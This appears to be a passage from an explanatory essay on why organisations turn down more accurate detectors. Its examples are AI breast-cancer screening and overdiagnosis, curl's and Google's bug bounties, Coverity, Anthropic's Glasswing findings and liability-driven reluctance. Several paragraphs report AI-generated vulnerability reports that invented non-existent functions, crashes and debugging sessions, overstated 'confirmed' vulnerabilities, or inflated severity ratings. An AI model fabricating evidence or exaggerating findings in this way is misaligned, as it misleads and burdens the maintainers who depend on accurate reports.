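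Raising the threshold does not necessarily solve this problem. If a detector scores tumours by their resemblance to labelled cancers, a typical-looking harmless tumour can score higher than a dangerous one that looks unusual. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this fault, because they use the same labels and count every detection of a harmless tumour as a success.

However, the argument does not establish that AI is worse than radiologists in this respect, since radiologists also learn from biopsy results. The comparison depends on whether the extra cancers an AI finds are more often harmless than those doctors already find. Later outcomes can provide some evidence. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the British evaluation of Google's system, reported that the AI detected 25% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between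 one screening and the next. Many of these cancers cause symptoms, so they are unlikely to be harmless.

Adamson and Welch proposed that a panel of pathologists label each biopsy and that the AI learn three categories: agreement that it is cancer, agreement that it is not, and disagreement. Patients in the disagreement category could then consider gentler treatment. This would stop engineers from treating doubtful cases as certain, but agreement about how a biopsy looks doesn't predict whether a cancer will grow, so a whole panel can correctly diagnose one that never would have.

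### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on AI and overdiagnosis comes from MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial described earlier. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to a control group whose mammograms were read by two radiologists, as usual. In the AI group, as *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening…* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes, a commercial product called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were supposed to look at the marks only after reading the image themselves.

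This cut the number of readings by 44.2%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Even so, screening detected more cancers in the AI group, 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in the control group. Gommers and colleagues then counted the interval cancers over the next two years and found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a reduction of 12%. The difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse.

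The table combines the two papers. Some of the interval counts and all the totals are calculated from their figures.

| | Found at screening (AI / control) | Interval cancers (AI / control) | Total (AI / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 338 / 262 | 82 / 93 | 420 / 355 |
| In situ | 68 / 45 | 7 / 4 | 75 / 49 |
| Invasive | 270 / 217 | 75 / 89 | 345 / 306 |
| Invasive, with a worse outlook | 98 / 77 | 43 / 59 | 141 / 136 |

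In situ cancers have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never will. The last row covers "non-luminal A" tumours, a group of subtypes that tend to be more aggressive.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. The other 65 may be tumours that would have appeared later or never. Chance may also explain part of the gap, although chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

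Radiologists with AI found 21 more cancers of aggressive subtypes at screening, and 16 fewer appeared afterwards, which is close to what earlier detection of dangerous tumours would produce. They also found 23 more in situ cancers, but there was no reduction later. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* reports the same pattern for luminal A tumours, the less aggressive invasive type, of which screening with AI found 21% more. But these numbers are small, and slow-growing tumours might take longer than two years to cause symptoms even if they are dangerous.

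Hernström and colleagues looked for overdiagnosis by examining the tumours' grade, a measure of how abnormal the cells look. Each group had only three low-grade cases of the main in situ cancer, so AI did not increase detection of the kind most likely to be harmless. Of the 21 extra cases of this cancer found with AI, 12 were high-grade and 9 were intermediate, and the researchers acknowledged that the intermediate ones might add to overdiagnosis. Among the 53 extra invasive cancers, however, 33 were grade I, the lowest grade.

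*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes a more favourable view. The panel thought the extra cancers pointed to a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But overdiagnosed tumours also tend to be small, as they were in South Korea. The shift among aggressive subtypes is better evidence of a benefit.

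Sensitivity cannot show whether finding more cancers is beneficial, because finding harmless tumours also raises it. The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. If the control group's radiologists had found another 65 tumours that would never have caused symptoms, their sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 77.9% with no change in the number of interval cancers.

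If the control group catches up in the next screening round, that would show that AI found some tumours earlier, but not that those tumours were dangerous, since a later mammogram can also find harmless ones. The number of advanced cancers in later years would be more informative. Neither result could show how much overdiagnosis AI and ordinary screening have in common, because the trial has no unscreened group.

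### Who does the extra work, and who pays?

In MASAI, radiologists in the AI group recalled 83 more women for further tests than those in the control group, 76 more with cancer and only 7 more without. The added follow-up work also included 65 more meetings about difficult cases, but the radiologists did 48,444 fewer readings.

The trial's low number of false alarms depended on radiologists rejecting many of the AI's warnings. They were told to recall women whose scans the AI rated as extra high risk, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. A hospital that skipped this check to save money would have far more follow-up work than the trial did.

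Results elsewhere vary with how programmes use AI. A Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite kept two readers and added AI. Detection on mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women and recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%, but the radiologists' reading workload did not fall. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and reading workload fell by a third. Neither study was a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed.

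A more sensitive system can therefore reduce the screening department's work while increasing the work of surgeons and cancer specialists. Whether the organisation as a whole welcomes this depends partly on how it earns its money. In the previous section's imaginary example, acting on a true finding cost the deployer 200, and System B cost 1,210 more than System A. If a hospital can bill 260 for acting on each true finding, it makes 60 each time, and System B leaves it 3,990 better off than System A. The profit is the same for a harmless tumour as for a deadly one, so the hospital has a financial reason to want more detection but none to care whether the detection is useful.

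South Korea, for example, has a single public insurer, but private doctors and hospitals charge for each service. Welch pointed out that they already owned ultrasound machines, charged patients directly for the scans, and earned more from biopsies of the nodules they found. Park and colleagues report that the economic burden of thyroid cancer rose from $257 million in 2000 to $1,724 million in 2010. People with high incomes had more screening, diagnoses and surgical complications, so the extra testing seems to have harmed them most often, although people with low incomes had higher mortality.

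The evidence comes from a single country with no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the boom was due to payment and how much to cheap equipment or public enthusiasm for early detection. It does show that a deployer can profit from finding too much disease.

A health service with a fixed budget has the opposite problem, because each extra finding uses money that it could spend on something else. It may recover the money if early treatment avoids expensive treatment later. Suppose that treating an extra finding costs t now, that catching a dangerous tumour early saves L later, and that a fraction q of the extra findings are harmless. The finding pays for itself only if

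(1 − q)L > t

The later saving has to be about 4% larger than the cost of treatment if q is 3.7%, the British estimate, and about 50% larger if q is 33%, the Slovenian estimate. Hernström and colleagues expect some savings because breast cancer costs more to treat at later stages, but the trial's cost-effectiveness analysis was still under way when they published. A health service can also decide that longer lives are worth paying for even when there is no saving.

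### When is reluctance reasonable?

Blackwell's theorem applies only to people who are free to ignore a result, and a cancer diagnosis is very hard to ignore. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, offered patients with small thyroid tumours regular scans instead of surgery, and The ASCO Post reports that few accepted. If a diagnosis leads almost automatically to an operation, not screening may be the only practical way to avoid needless operations. A well-informed patient might also decline screening, so reluctance to screen healthy people for thyroid cancer is not irrational.

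Doctors can also keep the test and change how they act on the results. The American College of Radiology recommended no further investigation of thyroid nodules found by chance if they are under 1.5 cm, or under 1 cm in patients younger than 35. In South Korea, surgeons moved towards removing only part of the thyroid, and these partial removals made up 56.6% of thyroid operations by 2018. The share of patients who had no thyroid surgery rose from 7.9% in 2012 to 14.9% in 2018. As treatment becomes gentler, detecting harmless disease does less damage, so there is less reason to reject a sensitive detector.

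Refusing the kind of AI support used in MASAI is harder to justify. It found more cancers with about the same number of false alarms and much less reading by radiologists, and the results for aggressive subtypes were also favourable. A programme worried about in situ and slow-growing tumours could reasonably wait for longer follow-up, but the trial did not show harm.

A screening programme would have more reason to worry about how it used the time saved by AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that guidelines have recently recommended extending mammography to women aged 70 to 74, among others. Older women are more likely to die of something else before a tumour causes symptoms, so screening more of them could raise the share of harmless findings even if the AI didn't change.

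Most recorded adoption decisions favour AI. ScienceBlog reports that several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark have adopted it, largely because they are short of staff. In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, Hall (2026) interviewed three radiologists who had brought AI into their own practices. These decisions show that deployers will accept a more sensitive system when it also saves labour, but not that they chose it for its sensitivity. They might have been just as willing to adopt an AI that saved the same time and found no extra cancers.

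South Korea's decline in thyroid cancer diagnoses is also well documented, but its cause is uncertain. According to *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*, diagnoses began to fall in 2012, whereas overdiagnosis became a major issue for Korean doctors only in 2014. None of these cases involves a hospital or insurer that rejected an AI because it found too many real cancers. Such refusals are inferred from the costs, and they would be hard to distinguish from refusals over price, staffing or a radiologist's legal exposure after overruling the AI.

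## Why do security teams and software maintainers turn away accurate reports?

Refusals are easier to document in software than in medicine, because companies and volunteer projects often announce which reports they will no longer accept. Several did so in 2026, after AI had made it much easier to search programs for security flaws. Their reasons differ, and only some put a more correct AI system at a disadvantage.

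Some teams have alert fatigue: they receive so many false alarms that they pay less attention to every report, including the accurate ones. Other teams receive mostly accurate reports but don't have time to fix every problem. A more accurate detector helps teams with alert fatigue, but it can add to the workload of teams that are short of time.

### When most alarms are false

In 2000 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson used Bayes' theorem to explain why systems that watch computers for intruders raise so many false alarms. In his example, an organisation's computers write a million log entries a day, and two break-ins a day each leave traces in ten entries. Only 20 entries in a million are then evidence of a break-in, a base rate of 0.002%. The positive predictive value, or share of flags that are real, is

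PPV = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where b is the base rate, s is the sensitivity and f is the share of harmless entries that the system flags by mistake. The table applies the formula to his example.

| Harmless entries flagged | False alarms per day | PPV at 100% sensitivity | PPV at 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% |
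| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 58% |

A system that flags 1 in 1,000 harmless cases has a specificity of 99.9%, higher than the 98.5% that radiologists reached in the Swedish mammography trial. With about a million harmless cases a day, it still raises about 1,000 false alarms daily, and at most 2% of its flags are real.

The people who review these flags would hardly notice an improvement in sensitivity. In the last row, increasing sensitivity from 70% to 100% raises the share of flags that are real from 58% to 67%. At 70% sensitivity, a tenfold cut in false alarms, from the third row to the fourth, raises that share from 12% to 58%. A vendor that wants to keep analysts' attention therefore has good reason to reduce false alarms first.

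Alert fatigue alone does not penalize a more correct system. A tired team should prefer the hypothetical System B from earlier sections to System A, because a larger share of System B's flags are real.

Analysts also use "false positive" for some alarms that are correct. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners who worked in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alarms, and interviewed 21. They reported at the USENIX Security conference in 2022 that practitioners described very high rates of false positives but attributed most of them to "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected the behaviour it was designed to find but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation. For example, an administrator who scans the company's network for weaknesses can look much like an intruder doing the same thing. The study was too small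 to measure how common benign triggers are, but it suggests that when deployers complain about false alarms, some of those alarms can be correct detections they have no use for.

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides may have been sound. In a later American study by Karen Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode about half of the alerts, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate.

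AI has widened the gap between the cost of producing a finding and the cost of checking it. A slide in Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quotes the security company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application, which cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours, or about 44 working weeks for one person, and cost $128,000 before anyone fixed anything. The quotation does not give the share of findings that were real, and the 30-minute figure appears to be an assumption.

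### Two bounties that closed because of false alarms

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, free data-transfer software installed in phones, cars, televisions and servers. The project used to pay a bounty to people who privately reported security flaws. In 2025 it received a flood of worthless AI-generated reports. The example in Stenberg's slides describes a function that does not exist and a crash that does not happen, with an invented debugging session as evidence. curl closed the bounty on February 1, 2026.

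Google suspended one of its bug bounties for the same reason in October. The programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 for reports of flaws in Google's open-source software (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions and said that "the vast majority" were not valid. It stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products, but kept accepting reports about its software supply chain.

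A freeze also turns away the minority of reports that are valid. Google did not give numbers, so we can't tell how many there were. Some may still reach the company. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, notes that Google directed researchers to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements, and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google's stated reason doesn't suggest that it wanted to know less about its own flaws.

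### When a better tool makes the numbers look worse

Long before current AI, companies that sold bug-finding tools learned that their customers were willing to fix only so many errors. Coverity sold a static analysis tool, which looks for errors in a program's source code without running it. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes what the company learned from about 700 customers. At one of them, the tool reported about 2,400 errors, and over time the staff fixed about 1,200. The customer then upgraded the tool, and the new version reported 3,600 errors. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone the staff's work and because the old version had missed so many errors.

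The number of errors a tool reports depends on both the quality of the program and the sensitivity of the tool. Ignoring false alarms, suppose a program contains 6,000 errors and the tool finds 40% of them, or 2,400. Developers then fix 1,200 errors, leaving 4,800, and a new version of the tool finds 75% of those, or 3,600. The program now has 20% fewer errors, but the manager's chart of reported errors shows 50% more. Bessey and colleagues explain that managers want this chart to fall over time because a falling chart earns them a bonus.

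Customers independently adopted a few rules for upgrades. Some never upgraded, which guaranteed an apparent improvement. Others avoided upgrading before a meeting, went back to the old version after trying the new one, or upgraded only the checks whose errors they mostly fixed. Some never upgraded before releasing their own software, when finding errors would have mattered most, and this was most common among companies that used the tool to decide whether the software was ready.

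Leaving some errors unfixed can be sensible. Customers with fewer than about 1,000 errors usually fixed them, while those with more tended to record the existing errors and fix only new ones. Bessey and colleagues considered this more rational than it seems, because much of the code in a large program has not changed for years and any repair might break it.

Coverity adapted to these preferences by trying to keep the set of reported errors from changing by more than 5% with each release. For a customer with 2,400 known errors, that allows about 120 changes, far fewer than the manager's upgrade produced. The limit ruled out whole classes of analysis because the engineers could not guarantee that those analyses would stay within it. Customers were upset even when a release reported more new errors than it dropped, and they wanted to know why the old ones had disappeared.

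The company also dropped checks that worked. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. These errors were not very hard to find, but they were difficult to explain to users. Partly for this reason, the commercial product was in some ways less capable than the research system it came from.

Poor explanations mattered because users often called an error false when they didn't understand it. Bessey and colleagues found that when more than 30% of a tool's reports were false positives, people started to ignore the tool, and real errors got lost among the false ones. Lower trust made users more likely to dismiss complicated errors as false, which lowered trust further. Confusing reports of real errors could also start this cycle. Coverity aimed for less than 20% false positives in its established checks,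 and it usually chose to raise fewer false alarms over finding more errors.

This is direct evidence that deployers' preferences can make a developer's product worse at detection. But it comes from one company's recollections, without counts of how many customers followed each rule, and Bessey and colleagues warn against drawing broad lessons from a single case. Customers also sometimes rewarded good detection. The easiest sale was to a team that had just suffered from a serious bug, if Coverity's tool could find that bug in the team's code.

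### Better reports, more work

curl's experience after it closed the bounty resembles Coverity's problem more than alert fatigue. In March 2026 the project returned to HackerOne, the website where it had previously received private reports, but did not offer money. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes what followed. Reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years, and worthless reports were no longer a problem. The share that proved to be real vulnerabilities recovered to 15% or 16%, at least as high as in 2024. More of the other reports than before described some genuine bug.

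By early summer, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg writes in his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the reports were taking up almost all of his working days and that he was working more than ever. Somebody has to verify each claim and judge its importance. If the claim is right, they also have to write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared, write a public advisory and keep the person who reported it informed. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days of work, and higher-quality reports take longer.

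Accuracy adds to the workload. As an invented example, suppose that seven reports arrive each week, each takes 4 hours to check, and each real vulnerability takes another 10 hours.

| Share of reports that are real vulnerabilities | Hours of work per week | Hours per vulnerability fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.5 | 90 |
| 15.5% | 39 | 36 |
| 50% | 63 | 18 |

Accurate reports are a better use of the team's time, because each vulnerability takes less work to find and fix. But if the team must handle every report, its weekly hours of work double as the share of real vulnerabilities rises from 5% to 50%. A team with 40 hours a week could handle the reports in the middle row but would fall further behind each week with the more accurate ones.

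The pressure at curl increased in the autumn. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week* for October 24 that the project was receiving about ten new reports a day. At 4 hours each, checking them would take 280 hours a week, not including time to fix any vulnerabilities.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012, paused new submissions for a similar reason. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, 80% of the program's payouts had gone to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne said AI-assisted research was changing the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Unlike Google's explanation, this reason applies even when the reports are accurate.

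### Why maintainers cannot ignore the excess

Blackwell's theorem implies that extra reports would not harm curl if its team could ignore them without penalty. Stenberg acknowledges that the team could ignore them all, but says it feels responsible for software that so many devices use. The team also has practical reasons to keep reading them.

Nobody knows which reports are serious before examining them. More than 90% of the reports submitted to curl in recent years fell below the two highest levels of severity. Then one report led the team to bring a release forward by several weeks. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release would fix a high-severity flaw, a rating curl had given to only two published vulnerabilities since 2021. The team could have missed that report if it had stopped reading reports.

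A refusal may also be overturned. Publicly known vulnerabilities receive a number in an international catalogue called CVE. curl considered dismissing every low-severity vulnerability, but Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the CVE system has an appeals process. If curl refuses to assign a number to a real vulnerability, someone else can assign one, and the team will have to deal with it anyway.

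Most private reports also come with a deadline. Anthropic, which uses its own AI models to search open-source software for flaws, has normally given maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details. For reports sent from January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic's reasoning is that models can help write fixes and that others are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. It acknowledges that the change may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will supply patches where possible, agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project, and allow more time for flaws that are hard to fix.

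A report with a deadline makes the software's users safer only if somebody acts on it in time. Ignoring it puts them at more risk, because after the deadline anyone can read about the flaw, whether or not the maintainer has fixed it, and attackers no longer have to find it independently.

curl responded by making minor reports public from the start. Since October 26, anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity must describe it in the project's public list of issues, where outsiders can help to assess and fix it. Stenberg concedes that this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers a slightly longer opportunity to exploit unfixed flaws. The policy is therefore partly a transfer of cost from an overloaded team to curl's users.

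### A real bug is not always a vulnerability

A report can correctly describe a fault and still be wrong about its importance for security. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) describes how curl now labels public reports. Each report gets one label while the team assesses it, then another that marks it as a low-severity vulnerability, a medium-severity vulnerability, or "just a bug". A bug still needs fixing, but only a vulnerability gets a CVE number and an advisory, which everyone who uses the software may have to respond to.

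The distinction affected the first scan of curl by Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives because the documentation already described the behaviour. The report also described about twenty bugs without classing them as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

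Many later reports described flaws that appear only when a program combines curl's options in ways that real programs almost never do. Others described faults that occur every time, so any developer would notice them at once. Stenberg argues that publishing advisories about such cases makes work for everyone and protects no users. He plans to classify fewer of them as vulnerabilities.

This resembles overdiagnosis but is easier to correct, because curl's maintainers can fix the bug without issuing an advisory. When they label a report "just a bug", they reject the security claim but still accept the finding.

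Maintainers also have an incentive to apply that label because it saves them work. The curl project tries to limit this temptation by assessing reports in public and reconsidering when someone objects convincingly. People who report flaws can have the opposite bias. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic's Claude models rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

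### What the Glasswing figures measure

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Mythos for finding and fixing flaws. The company also searches open-source software with its models and publishes the results. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity compared 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and called the result a "staggering failure". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge a rival source.

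Both numbers match Anthropic's records, but most of the findings had never reached a maintainer. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard lists the following totals for November 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including unreviewed findings | 5,087 |
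| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or possible vulnerability that a model has produced, before any person checks it. Maintainers had no opportunity to fix or refuse about 87% of the candidates because they had not received them. The main obstacle so far has been Anthropic's own capacity. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates because it lacked people to validate them.

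The number of fixes also depends on the source. KIberblick found that 217 is the number of entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, a list that includes duplicates and withdrawn findings. The dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck's own research also suggests that 217 is too low, since it identified 442 CVE numbers for flaws that Anthropic had found. (A CVE number does not prove that a patch exists.)

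By the dashboard's count, maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports they received and patched about 12% of the reported flaws. They had not acknowledged the other 1,452 reports, which could mean refusal but could equally mean a backlog, an abandoned project or a report that had only just arrived. Anthropic describes patches as a lagging indicator because they take a long time to create.

Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Garrity also took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but in the ledger a "duplicate" is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The ledger generally lists flaws that were already known as "withdrawn," a category that rose from 245 to 419. The duplicates are still a legitimate complaint, because Anthropic had already sent many of them to maintainers, who may have spent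 time on the same flaw twice.

Outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be true positives, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Their figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because the affected code is hard to reach. It therefore measures whether a bug exists more than whether the maintainer would want a report about it.

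VulnCheck contrasts this rate with curl's response to 34 reports from Anthropic. Stenberg's team decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed nine, so only about a quarter of the assessed reports were vulnerabilities. However, VulnCheck links these reports to Anthropic's new scanning service, which sends findings to maintainers without human review. The results therefore do not directly test the 94.2% rate, but they show how much checking the service leaves to maintainers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

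Smaller numbers of carefully checked reports may fare better. KIberblick, which runs its own search, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects. It checks each finding before contacting anyone and includes a demonstration in the report. These steps could explain why its rate is higher than Anthropic's 12%, but so could easier bugs, more responsive projects or more time for fixes.

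### Bans on AI-generated reports

Some maintainers at GNOME, which produces a desktop environment for Linux, prohibit AI-generated text in reports. Such a ban turns away accurate reports along with bad ones because it depends on who or what wrote a report. This was an easy way to filter reports in 2025, when AI-generated text was a good sign that a report was worthless. It works less well now that accurate reports also come from AI.

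GNOME developer Michael Catanzaro opposes the bans in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026). Catanzaro argues that AI now produces the overwhelming majority of vulnerability reports, so a project that bans AI-generated reports might as well ban all vulnerability reports. The flaws would remain, and attackers could find them with the same tools. Catanzaro wants projects that keep their bans to leave GNOME's development site, and says other GNOME software should not depend on them.

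Defenders of the bans usually reply that people should read what the AI has found and rewrite the report themselves, which would filter out people who do not understand what they are submitting. Catanzaro objects that reporting a flaw is a voluntary service, and that people who face extra work will probably move on to another project or publish the flaw elsewhere. Someone who finds 100 flaws would need months to rewrite the reports, on top of checking them and proposing fixes.

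Catanzaro agrees with much of the maintainers' complaint. AI-generated reports are usually too long and often exaggerate the danger, and some contain invented evidence. Even good reports can overwhelm volunteers if there are enough of them, and reviewing a proposed fix is more work. Catanzaro's proposals would stop maintainers from rejecting reports merely because AI wrote them, but would not give maintainers more time.

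Bans on AI-assisted bug reports appear to be uncommon, although the best figure also covers code and other contributions. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. About one project in ten banned AI-assisted contributions, and about a third formally allowed them. Maintainers of large projects named burnout as their greatest concern about AI-assisted work.

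### Too little time, or a wish not to know?

A team may leave an accurate report unanswered because it is overloaded or because it would rather not know about the flaw. One way to tell is to see whether the team fixes more flaws when it gets more help. An overloaded team should, whereas one that would rather not know would have no reason to.

The maintainer of radare2, a tool for examining compiled programs, works on its more than a million lines of code as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), written under the name pancake, he describes asking Anthropic for a scan and receiving 372 reports two weeks later. Each came with a way to reproduce the flaw, and he found no false positives. The project's rules required him to disclose and fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours, which was impossible for one person with 372 of them.

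He asked his employer for two weeks to work on the reports and, using AI coding tools, fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days. The scan also supplied patches, but many needed reworking because they treated a symptom or missed similar bugs nearby. His own searches then expanded the list to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that required larger changes to the program. He was short of time but clearly wanted to know about the flaws, since he asked for the scan and then kept looking for more.

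curl's behaviour also suggests a lack of capacity. Before the Mythos scan, the project had already used several AI tools to search its own code, and their findings had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to pay for support so that the project can hire more developers. Its plan to reject more vulnerabilities comes closer to a preference for fewer findings, but it applies to those that Stenberg believes do not hurt users.

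The case of Coverity's furious manager is different because more programmers would not have solved the problem. They could have brought the error count down faster, but it would still have jumped after the upgrade. A company that refuses upgrades before meetings is trying to keep that count from rising. The same staff might have welcomed the new version if their manager had judged them by how many errors they fixed.

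Other potential customers did not care about the errors. Bessey and colleagues describe showing developers a serious memory error and hearing that the program would crash and somebody would call. They thought this indifference could come from a lack of accountability, since nobody takes the blame for a bug that testers cannot reproduce. A tool that finds the error and shows how it happens removes that excuse, so developers may welcome it less even when they have plenty of time for repairs.

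## When is it safer for an organisation not to know?

A company can sometimes escape liability for a danger that nobody measured. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what the defendant knew or should have known. Someone who falls ill after eating contaminated lettuce may struggle to show that the processing plant had any reason to suspect that batch. But if an AI system warned the plant about the batch and the plant shipped it anyway, the warning in its records is strong evidence against the plant.

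A more accurate detector gives a plant more such warnings, which the plant cannot safely ignore if it may have to hand its records to an opponent's lawyers.

### The food plant's calculation

Alexander and colleagues set out the plant's decision as a comparison of costs. A camera that reveals contamination may also raise productivity, for example by finding ripe fruit for harvesting. But after each warning, the firm must either pay to deal with the risk or accept a greater chance that a court will later hold it liable. A firm that considers only its own costs therefore adopts the system only if

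G > ΔM + ΔL

where G is the gain in productivity, ΔM is the increase in what the firm spends on dealing with risks, and ΔL is the change in its expected liability.

Suppose that one batch of a plant's lettuce is contaminated each year, that eating it would cause $1 million of harm, and that recalling it costs $300,000. If the plant ships the batch without knowing about the contamination, the victims win full compensation 10% of the time, which costs the plant $100,000 on average. If it knows and ships the batch anyway, they win 60% of the time, which costs it $600,000 on average. A plant that knows will therefore recall the batch. Each correct warning raises the plant's costs by $200,000 and spares consumers $1 million of harm.

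A camera that catches 80% of contaminated batches raises the plant's costs by an average of $160,000 a year, and one that catches 95% raises them by $190,000. If either camera would save $175,000 a year in labour, the plant would buy the less accurate one. It would go without a camera rather than buy the more accurate one, which would add a net $15,000 a year to its costs.

The evidence that real firms think this way comes from interviews with 66 people, which began in 2021. Forty-five of them, mostly tenured academics, belonged to the research institute that funded the work. The other 21 included people from food companies, government and the legal profession. The interviews suggested that lawyers may sometimes advise clients who already comply with the law not to adopt newer AI tools, to leave less evidence of negligence if someone sues. Alexander and colleagues concluded that, in some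 cases, the better these algorithms work, the less likely a business may be to adopt them.

Only a few participants described the problem, and the researchers clarified the details in unrecorded conversations with other researchers and legal professionals. They did not measure how often lawyers give this advice, how often clients follow it, or how many firms adopted any tool. They acknowledge that their data cannot show whether the reasons for adoption outweigh the reasons against it. Some companies, which may be larger, instead adopt as many new tools as they can, believing this best protects their finances and reputation. Others may hold back only because they cannot afford to replace their paper records.

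Alexander and colleagues suggest that early adopters could receive temporary legal protection, that an AI's warnings could expire after a set period, or that developers could add noise to the output to give the user some plausible deniability. Adding noise makes a system less informative in Blackwell's sense, so developers would be selling firms a deliberately worse detector because the firms might refuse a better one.

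### Harms that are hard to trace

Wagner (1997) made a similar argument about chemicals much earlier. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, she argued that American courts gave manufacturers "immunity for ignorance" and imposed a "penalty for knowledge". Her argument concerns latent harms, such as a cancer that appears decades after exposure to a product.

To win such a case, the victim needs scientific research showing that the product can cause the disease. Some of the missing knowledge cannot be obtained by experiment, for example because researchers cannot ethically test poisons on people. The rest is missing only because nobody has paid for the tests. Wagner objected that courts made victims responsible for both gaps, even though the manufacturer was in a better position to do the tests. A manufacturer that tested its product might produce the evidence victims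 needed, while one that did no research could usually avoid liability, since neither victims nor the government were likely to do it instead.

Some courts protected manufacturers whose research had matched the state of the art. But victims could usually choose where to sue, and courts disagreed about what that standard required. A manufacturer whose testing fell slightly short could lose this protection, and plaintiffs could still use any unfavourable results against it.

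According to Wagner, no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market. This fits the argument but does not show how much of the gap was due to liability. Testing is also expensive, and a company that pays for it cannot keep all the benefits. Wagner held the law only partly responsible.

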